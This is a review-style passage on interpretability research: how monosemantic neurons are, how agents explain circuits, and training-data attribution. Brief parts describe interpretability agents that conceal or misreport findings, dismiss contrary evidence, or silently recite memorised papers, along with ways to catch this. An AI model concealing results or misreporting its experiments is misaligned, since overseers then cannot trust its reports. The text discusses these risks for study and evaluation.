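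For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this kind of model multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts each end, or pole, separately, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. One neuron that seemed hopeless to explain, in an example quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, was active on the letters "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Once the addresses were decoded and the Bengali was translated, these turned out to be "pr" words too.

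### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% don't form a trend

Hindustan Times also reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This figure and the other two each measure something different, so comparing them doesn't show rapid progress.

| Figure | Network | Unit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
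| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | A short explanation predicts over half of the variation in activity |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 2023 criterion is much stricter in one respect, because a neuron could have one clear meaning and still fail the prediction test. For example, a neuron for rivers might activate strongly on some rivers and weakly on others for no obvious reason. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the last figure. If 90% of poles have a single meaning and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single meaning at each pole, and even those two meanings may differ.

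The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same network, but they come from different explainers and use different definitions of success. With a sample of 500 neurons, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap. Scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure would show how much of the gain comes from better explanations.

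Cammarata acknowledges that his numbers are imprecise. The share depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He says he kept a rough figure in the essay because early reviewers felt they had no reference point without one. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important update, but also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

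### Does a neuron grow its jobs one from another?

The part of Cammarata's essay that matters most for training dynamics is his account of how neurons come to have several meanings, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron begins with one job and takes on related ones, which lead to others in turn. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings in a finished network would call the neuron polysemantic.

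Under superposition, by contrast, each new meaning a neuron acquires during training should be unrelated to its existing ones, except that they rarely occur together. The two accounts can look alike in a finished network, but comparing checkpoints from training should let us tell them apart.

Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, an image model, and followed the least legible neurons he could find through training. He saw them spread into what he calls "reasonable, adjacent territory". Tracking the least legible neurons was a good choice because they are the most likely to show superposition, but he also judged what counted as adjacent, which weakens the result. For language models, his summary of the argument offers the "iy" neuron without naming a model or any checkpoints. The Qwen3-32B audit and the work by Tigges and colleagues both concern finished models, so they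 can show that a neuron's functions are related, but not which came first.

A neuron with related meanings could also have developed differently during training. Xu and colleagues' feature for "firm" narrowed to companies, whereas Cammarata's neuron gained meanings. However, the "firm" feature was an SAE feature, and neurons may behave differently.

Anyone could use Pythia's checkpoints to test whether neurons generalise or take on unrelated meanings when they become active on new kinds of passage. Each time this happens, a judge would see the new passage next to two unlabelled sets of older ones, one from the same neuron at the previous checkpoint and one from another neuron in the same layer, and guess which set came from the same neuron. The judge should be right well over half the time if neurons generalise, but do no better than chance if they take on unrelated meanings.

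### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda worked out how the small network adds modulo 113 and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

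The worry about loose definitions is serious because people are very good at finding a common thread afterwards. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives an imaginary example, meant to support Cammarata, of a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The explanation given is that Italy makes all of them, but one could find a similar link for almost any list. The V-shape explanation is better because it predicts that other pointed things will activate the neuron and round things will not, and Cammarata reports both. For the 90% figure, a useful comparison would be how often the same agents find "one main job" in a fake neuron, made by mixing the top passages of several real ones.

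Cammarata responds in the essay that it matters why things share a neuron, and that little depends on where one draws the line. He has also partly conceded the point about wording. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision clarifying that the famous neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author, relies less on subjective judgement about what belongs together. For each neuron, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. If cats and cars reached a neuron by different routes and had different effects, they would fall into separate groups, even if one phrase described both. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered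 far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the essay's title suggests.

Shone and Dunlap, working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a compatible result two weeks later. They looked at what neurons add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still mean one thing in one text and something unrelated in another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits. Together, these results make a good case for trying neurons first, but a weaker case that the idea of superposition was a mistake.

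Nanda's other objection, which Hindustan Times reports, is harder to answer. Even if researchers understand some of what each neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that the picture is complete. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A network with 131,000 neurons has more than 8 billion pairs, and explanations of single neurons don't cover any of them.

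Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations matter little on average. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That average could hide a large effect on a few rare texts, and a dangerous behaviour might well be rare. Cammarata hopes that explanations will constrain one another as more of the network is explained, like answers in a crossword. He may be right, but he calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative.

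### Twenty million explanations

To find out how neurons acquire their meanings, researchers would have to explain them at many checkpoints. The billion-weight Pythia has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, so explaining every neuron at every public checkpoint would take

$$16 \times 8{,}192 \times 154 = 20{,}185{,}088$$

explanations, about 66 times as many as GPT-2 XL has neurons. If each one used 3,000 tokens of reading and writing, the total would be about 61 billion tokens, a fifth of what Pythia saw in training. The explainer would also be far larger than Pythia. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token a model reads and six for each token it trains on. With an explainer of 100 billion weights, the explanations would then take about seven times as much computation as the training run they describe, before any scoring.

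Most of that work would be repetition. Neurons are easier to track than SAE features because neuron 512 in a layer is the same unit at every checkpoint, although what it responds to may change. A program could run a fixed set of texts through every checkpoint and correlate each neuron's activations with those at the checkpoint where it was last explained. It should use that checkpoint rather than the previous one because many small changes can add up to a large one. If the correlation stayed above 0.95, say, the program would keep the old explanation. If neurons needed five explanations each on average, the total would fall to about 655,000.

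This shortcut would tend to skip the events Cammarata describes. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 100 tokens in the test texts and then grows an offshoot that adds two more. The correlation between its old and new activations is about $100/\sqrt{100\times 102}$, or 0.99, so the program would keep the old explanation and miss the new meaning. The program would also need to write a new explanation whenever the neuron activates strongly on a passage that used to leave it silent.

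The untrained network at step 0 needs only a sample, as a control, and the checkpoints at steps 1, 2 and 4 probably need little more. Leaving out neurons whose removal barely affects the loss could omit the early history of neurons that become important, since a neuron that does nothing at step 2,000 may matter at step 20,000. Choosing the important neurons at the end of training and working backwards misses anything that formed and then disappeared.

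How much researchers can skip also depends on the question. A random sample of 500 neurons at each stage of training is enough to estimate what share of neurons have one job, and requires 77,000 explanations for the whole run. A sample of that size would probably miss a mechanism that nobody knew about. If the mechanism involves 25 neurons, the sample has about a 9% chance of including any of them.

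Errors would also accumulate. A language model that explains the same neuron twice may word its answers differently, and a program that compares them may record a change where there was none. If that happened in 5% of comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, the analysis of a full run would record about a million false changes. A safer method would be to show the explainer unlabelled passages from both checkpoints together and ask whether they differ. In some trials, both sets of passages should come from the same checkpoint without the explainer being told, to measure how often it reports a difference that isn't there.

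## AI agents that run interpretability experiments

When a language model describes a neuron from the passages that activate it, the description is a guess that somebody still has to test. An interpretability agent runs the tests itself and uses each result to revise the explanation or choose the next test.

### One round of the loop

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE. One of the small networks they gave it reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were "x". For the sequence c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent gets a few inputs with their outputs and a list of the circuit's components, but not the rule, and has to work out what each component does.

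HyVE begins with the feed-forward block in the first layer. It writes code to record the block's output and finds that the output has a different size on "x" than on other letters. It hypothesises that the block detects whether the current letter is "x". To test this, it plans to swap the block's outputs between an "x" and another letter and check whether the network behaves as if the letters had changed. If "c" in the example is given the output for "x", the network's answers should become 1, 1 and 2/3.

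If the result supports the hypothesis, the agent moves on to the next component, an attention head that averages these detections. If not, it adds the failed hypothesis to its notes and proposes another, up to three in total. When its code crashes, it reads the error message and may try again, up to five attempts per stage. At the end, it writes a short description of each component and of what the whole network does.

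Researchers at MIT presented an early agent of this kind in December 2023, along with FIND, a benchmark of functions whose behaviour is known in advance. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* gives the example of an artificial neuron that responds to ground transport. An agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", finds the strongest response to "car", and then tries planes and boats. If it never tries trains, it might wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to road transport. The MIT agents failed to describe almost half of the benchmark's functions accurately, often because they tested too few inputs where a function behaved irregularly.

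A successor called MAIA studied real image models. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron for which the images that most activated it showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers, then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response rose. MAIA tended to wrongly confirm its first hypothesis, so the team had a separate copy of the language model summarise the results.

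### Good guesses and weak tests

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. Each circuit began as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer. Retraining then made the weights look more like those of an ordinary network without changing what each component did. The program therefore provides a correct description of every component, which the agent is unlikely to have read in a paper.

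| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task it described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row is the least informative because there were only five labels, and 72 of the 163 components had the same one. An agent that always gave that label would score 44%. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

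People also rated the individual steps for 17 components. Hypotheses from the three commercial models almost always followed from what the agent had observed, but the tests were worse. For example, one hypothesis was that a block combined information from earlier words to detect spam, and the agent tested it by ablating a neuron to see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the neuron mattered, but not whether the block combined information. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

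When the team removed the testing stage and kept the first hypothesis, Gemini's score for describing the task fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's from 75% to 65%. The other two models lost 3 points or fewer. Most of the correct answers therefore didn't depend on testing. The agent can see examples of inputs and outputs, so it can often infer the task without looking inside the network.

A comparison with Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of the circuits confirms this. Claude Code had the same language model and information as HyVE, but no fixed procedure. Both described the task correctly 77% of the time, but that score does not reflect that Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in 4.

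Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, that take part in adding three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits but got seven of these ten wrong, usually because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a good score on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones, where many components contain information that the network never uses.

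### Finding the right feature

HyVE starts with a circuit that somebody else has located. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with a second loop that searches for features to explain. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, this loop runs Spanish and non-Spanish prompts through the model, tests every SAE feature for a difference in activity between the two groups, and ranks the features with the largest reliable differences. A language model then discards most of the candidates.

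The explanation loop starts with one of these features and an initial explanation of it. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the explanation on seven measures, and revises it where it scored worst. One feature's initial explanation was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised explanations all correctly described it as responding to informal French.

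In up to four rounds of revision, a revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because after four rounds there are four revisions and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would still win 80% of the time. With Gemini and Claude, the wins were spread fairly evenly over the five versions. Chance would explain less of this result if the loop often stopped early, because there would be fewer revisions to choose from. Comparing the original with only the final revision, on new text, would be a much better test.

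The evidence for the search loop is stronger. The features it found for five language families, and for code, mathematics and harmful content, were significantly more active on matching prompts than on random ones. In a network designed to be easy to interpret, it also found neurons that people had identified by hand. But the loop needs prompts sorted into groups beforehand, so it can only find features for distinctions that somebody has already thought of.

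*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents on a similar search. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and had to find the best match among 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It could write its own texts and see which features they activated. The evaluators then compared its choice with a feature that experts had chosen.

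| | Best agent score | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features on texts about the concept | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separating these texts from others | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent led each of the first three rows. The most telling failures came from misreading results. In one run on Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Portuguese sentence and translated it into English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms and picked one that was strongly active on a medical history without any symptoms. Its report dismissed that activation as negligible.

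Agents could also use controls well. For the concept "cat", Opus 5 found a feature that was active on sentences about cats, then tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature was also active on both, so it was detecting the letters "cat", and the agent correctly rejected it.

Two features of the benchmark make the gap to the experts hard to interpret. The agents' tool measured activations only, so they had to submit a feature without trying to steer with it. Part of their low steering score therefore reflects the tool. The prominence score is also relative to the experts' choice. If $r$ is the average rank of the agent's feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ that of the experts' feature, the score is

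$$100\times\frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r+r_{\text{exp}}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated Portuguese perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature, but it scored 4 for prominence because its average rank number was about 49 times as large. If the experts' feature ranked second on average, Sol's would have ranked about 99th out of 131,072. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how the feature will be used.

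### Why agreeing with a published paper proves little

Unlike Khan's circuits and FIND, natural networks don't come with known answers, so one way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers did. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and explained why they distrusted the results.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied circuits from six published analyses. For each component of a circuit, it started with 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. In every round it interpreted the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and requested more experiments. It could check where an attention head attended or which tokens a component's output favoured, and it could replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. An average analysis took 4.5 rounds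 and 14 tool calls. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of measurements and wrote an explanation in a single pass. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage, at least by this measure.

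The published answers used to grade agents can be wrong, so an agent can lose marks for reporting its results accurately. Tigges and colleagues (2024) labelled one head in the 160-million-weight Pythia model a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label, so Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

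Memorisation is a worse problem. The best-known circuit in the set completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". When the team simply asked Claude about this circuit, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the paper.

The memorisation was easy to overlook because the agent didn't mention that it recognised the task and usually avoided the paper's terminology. Its answers were also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation. For other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task without running any experiments.

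To see how much the agent relied on its measurements, the team mixed them with shuffled copies:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. If it were only reciting the paper, even pure noise ($\alpha=1$) should have done little harm, so it was using the measurements. Below 0.7 the noise made little difference, which is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have found the real pattern by comparing prompts, since the real signal recurs in the same place while shuffled values land at random.

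Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that decide where each head attends, and separately the weights that decide what it passes on. If $J_{\text{where}}$ and $J_{\text{what}}$ measure how much each exchange changes the predictions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for no change), the distance between the heads is

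$$d=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{J_{\text{where}}}+\sqrt{J_{\text{what}}}\right)$$

A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ scores 0.5, and a head in the wrong group gets a negative score. The table gives averages over all heads.

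| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but mostly worse than those in the papers. On the circuit that Claude had memorised, the agent did better than the single pass, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

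The swap test also has limitations. It evaluates only the grouping, not the descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and explain every group wrongly. It applies only to attention heads. Two heads could also do the same job in different layers but need their input in different forms, so swapping them would break the model even if they were grouped correctly. The team presents the test as a proof of concept, which seems fair. It could already be useful for choosing between several runs of an agent, because the runs differ a lot.

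### When the original authors mark the work

Explaining a known circuit is a narrow task, and much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this skill with two questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have memorised the answers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work. The study tested AI research in general, although both questions concerned the behaviour of trained models.

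The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. They did not get stuck in a loop of errors, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted they would. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen. The agent tried a few signals taken from the model's internals, and when these failed, concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An automated reviewer had made nearly the same objection, pointing out that six hand-designed statistics weren't enough to establish it. The agents received many such criticisms, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better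 experiments.

They also gave up on their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own preferred answers, and two questions are a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and much of the agents' work, so others can check whether the verdicts were fair.

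A well-written paper can also be based on faulty experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by examining and running the code as well as reading the text. Its automated evaluator was tested on 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. Its judgments broadly matched those of human experts, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This kind of check would catch a result that doesn't reproduce, but it is less clear whether it would catch the problem Nguyen described, where the experiments worked but the conclusion went far beyond them.

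### What an agent would need to study training

The interpretability agents described here worked on fully trained networks or on synthetic functions. To study training across checkpoints, an agent would need to run the same intervention at any checkpoint, recognise a feature after its direction has changed, and look up the text the network was trained on between checkpoints. Pythia's public data and checkpoints already make most of this possible.

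If each analysis takes 14 tool calls, the agent would need about 310,000 calls to analyse all 144 components of the billion-weight Pythia model at every public checkpoint, which is too many to be practical. If a component changes its role once and keeps the new one, the agent could find the interval in which it changed in about eight steps by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. This would miss a role that appears and then disappears, so the agent would also need to take a quick measurement at every checkpoint to decide where to look.

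Memorisation would be a problem here too. A language model trained on papers about induction heads could report roughly when they form without running any experiments. Olsson and colleagues' altered architecture would be a good test for this, because it makes in-context learning appear earlier than usual. An agent would give the wrong step if it repeated the usual timing from the literature instead of using its measurements.

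Checking so many features also produces a flood of false alarms. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 features at each of 154 checkpoints for a difference from the untrained network, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If nothing has changed, it will still report about

$$1{,}000\times154\times0.05=7{,}700$$

differences. These may not look like noise. If the agent uses the same texts at every checkpoint, a chance peculiarity of the texts can affect a feature throughout. The 7,700 false alarms could then consist of 50 features that each seem different at all 154 checkpoints, which would look like a very stable finding.

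Now suppose that 2,000 of the 154,000 comparisons involve a real change and the agent detects them all. It will also report about 7,600 false ones, so nearly four in five of its findings will be wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search loop uses a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when it tests many features at once. It sorts the $m$ results by their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which

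$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$. In this example the threshold would be about 0.0007 instead of 0.05, and only about 100 of the 2,100 accepted findings would be false. The usual guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of dependence between them, so an agent should also repeat its main findings on new texts, and ideally on a run with another random seed.

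Correcting for multiple testing works only if the agent counts every test. If an agent runs 14 independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 51% chance that at least one will appear to support it. If the agent reports only that one, the result looks convincing. The software around the agent should therefore record every test automatically, including those the agent abandons.

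### Trusting the explainer

Nobody fully understands the language models used to explain other networks, but people can test some of their claims without knowing how the models produced them. For example, if an agent predicts that swapping two outputs will change the answer to 2/3, anyone can check the code and run the swap.

An experiment can only check what the agent has claimed, and the agent also decides which features to examine, which results to mention and when to stop. It could therefore miss or conceal something while describing everything else accurately. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception. They also worry about ordinary mistakes, because a single model can repeat the same error for every feature it explains, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another. A long, well-organised report may also persuade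 people to stop checking.

Their main safeguard is for experts to review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. For the 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint in the billion-weight Pythia, they would have to read about 1,100 explanations. This is a good way to estimate the overall error rate, but it can easily miss rare errors. If ten explanations conceal something important, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them.

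Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating explanations with different language models and investigating where they disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of problems independently, they will both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same problems, they will both miss 10%. Models from different companies may have been trained on the same papers, as Claude and GPT-5 had in Haklay's experiment. Causal tests are a better check because their results don't depend on either model's training data.

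Another proposal is to plant features designed to mislead the explainer and test whether its explanations are wrong as a result. A similar test could help measure how often an agent misses changes that happen during training. Researchers could train a small network so that a circuit forms and later disappears, give the agent the checkpoints without mentioning the circuit, and count how often the agent reports it.

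The survey recommends that regulators treat automated explanations as hypotheses until people or causal tests have validated them, and re-evaluate them whenever the explained model is fine-tuned. This is demanding for a network in training because its weights change at every step. An explanation that passed its tests at step 10,000 would need new tests at step 20,000, even if the agent's description of the component stayed the same.

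## Linking what a network learned to its training data

A correct explanation of a circuit doesn't tell a developer how to get a different one, which requires changing the architecture, the loss, the learning rate or the data. Data are the easiest of these to change selectively, because a developer can remove text about one subject and leave the rest alone. To do this usefully, the developer needs to know which text matters. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour.

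### Adding up the effect of each step

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn. A small training step on an example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two examples' gradients at the current weights $w$, written $\nabla\ell(w,z)$ and $\nabla\ell(w,z')$. An ideal account would add this up over every step that used $z$. Since developers rarely save the weights at every step, the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints instead:

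$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z')$$

Suppose a network has two weights and two checkpoints. Let $z$ be a training sentence about Warsaw and $z'$ a question about Poland's capital.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Training gradient | Test gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 0.070 |
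| Late | 0.01 | (0.5, 0) | (−1, 2) | −0.5 | −0.005 |

The total is 0.065, so the sentence helped the network answer the question. The late checkpoint alone would suggest that the sentence did slight harm. The difference matters because researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

Garima and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier after giving 10% of its 50,000 training images a wrong label. A mislabelled image should have a large influence on its own loss, because little else in the data supports the wrong label. When they ranked the images by this self-influence, the first 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, compared with under 50% for two other methods. The ranking also depended on the checkpoint used. More mislabelled deer and frogs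 appeared near the top with an early checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

The classifier saw every image 270 times, whereas a language model sees most passages once or a few times. Summing over all of Pythia's checkpoints would therefore estimate the effect a passage would have had if training had used it at every checkpoint. Because Pythia's data order is public, a researcher could instead use the first checkpoint after the passage appeared, which for most of the run is at most 1,000 steps later. The formula would also need adjusting for the Adam optimizer. A bigger obstacle is that computing a gradient for each of the 146 million training sequences at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as the original training run.

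### Estimating what would happen without an example

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, address a different question: how would the loss on $z'$ change if someone removed $z$ from the data and trained the network again? Retraining once per example is impossible for a language model, so the method estimates the answer from the final weights $w^*$:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla\ell(w^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(w^*,z)$$

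$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves in every direction. A positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on $z'$.

Suppose both gradients are (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. The plain dot product is 2, and each weight contributes 1. The influence function gives 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, nearly all of it from the second weight, because the rest of the data constrain that weight only weakly.

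The inverse doesn't exist if the curvature is zero in any direction, and neural networks have many such directions, the same unconstrained ones that lower the LLC. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every curvature, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. Like the LLC, influence functions also assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true even at the end of training.

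For a network with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, leaves out curvature and compares gradients. TrackStar estimates curvature from correlations between compressed gradients, and K-FAC represents the curvature of each linear layer with two much smaller tables.

Even an exact influence function can mislead a developer. If a hundred passages contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the network learned the fact from them collectively. TracIn would identify each passage as influential, but the developer couldn't tell from its scores how many to remove.

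### Checking the scores by retraining

To test whether high attribution scores identify the right training text, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw the full data, while the other saw the data without sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model learned to prefer "himself" to "herself", it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences, so attribution should rank them highly. The team also subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect wording from its influence on the correct wording, to cancel out the effect of whatever the two share.

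On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. The number that did varied with the phenomenon, model size and attribution method, as did the way the others were relevant. Earlier results on facts were also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, TrackStar found such documents less reliably than a keyword search did.

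A method that traces a network's answer back to its training data may be right to pick a sentence that doesn't state the answer. A sentence about the capital of France might teach a network how to answer questions about capitals in general, and so influence its answer about Poland. But a developer who wants to remove the network's knowledge of Poland's capital would still need to find the sentences that state it.

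For design, the most important test is whether changing the selected data has the predicted effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the one that supports their preferred claim about where a behaviour came from.

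In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a text the model has generated. They nudge the model towards and away from that text, then measure which training examples change most in loss. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call attribution a "fundamental open problem". For now, attribution scores are best used to choose which training examples to test in a retraining experiment.

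### How internal structure responds to data

All these methods explain a network's predictions. Susceptibilities apply a similar idea to its internals by measuring how strongly an internal quantity responds to a small change in the training data distribution. Baker and colleagues introduced them for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025).

For an attention head $C$, the internal quantity $\phi_C$ is the one behind the weight-refined LLC: the rise in average loss when noise disturbs only that head's weights. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after the text $x$, and $L$ is the average loss, the head's susceptibility to that token is

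$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big)$$

The covariance is calculated across many disturbed copies of the network. Suppose three copies have $\phi_C$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their losses on the token exceed the average loss by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The covariance is −0.013, so the susceptibility is 0.013. More weight on this token would favour the copies that predict it better, which here have a higher $\phi_C$, so the expected value of $\phi_C$ would rise.

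A researcher can therefore estimate the response from a single checkpoint, without retraining. Some evidence suggests that these estimates reflect real structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorts tokens into groups by their susceptibilities, and Wang and Murfet report in *Patterning* (2026) that half the groups from a 14-million-weight Pythia model matched SAE features from a 70-million-weight one.

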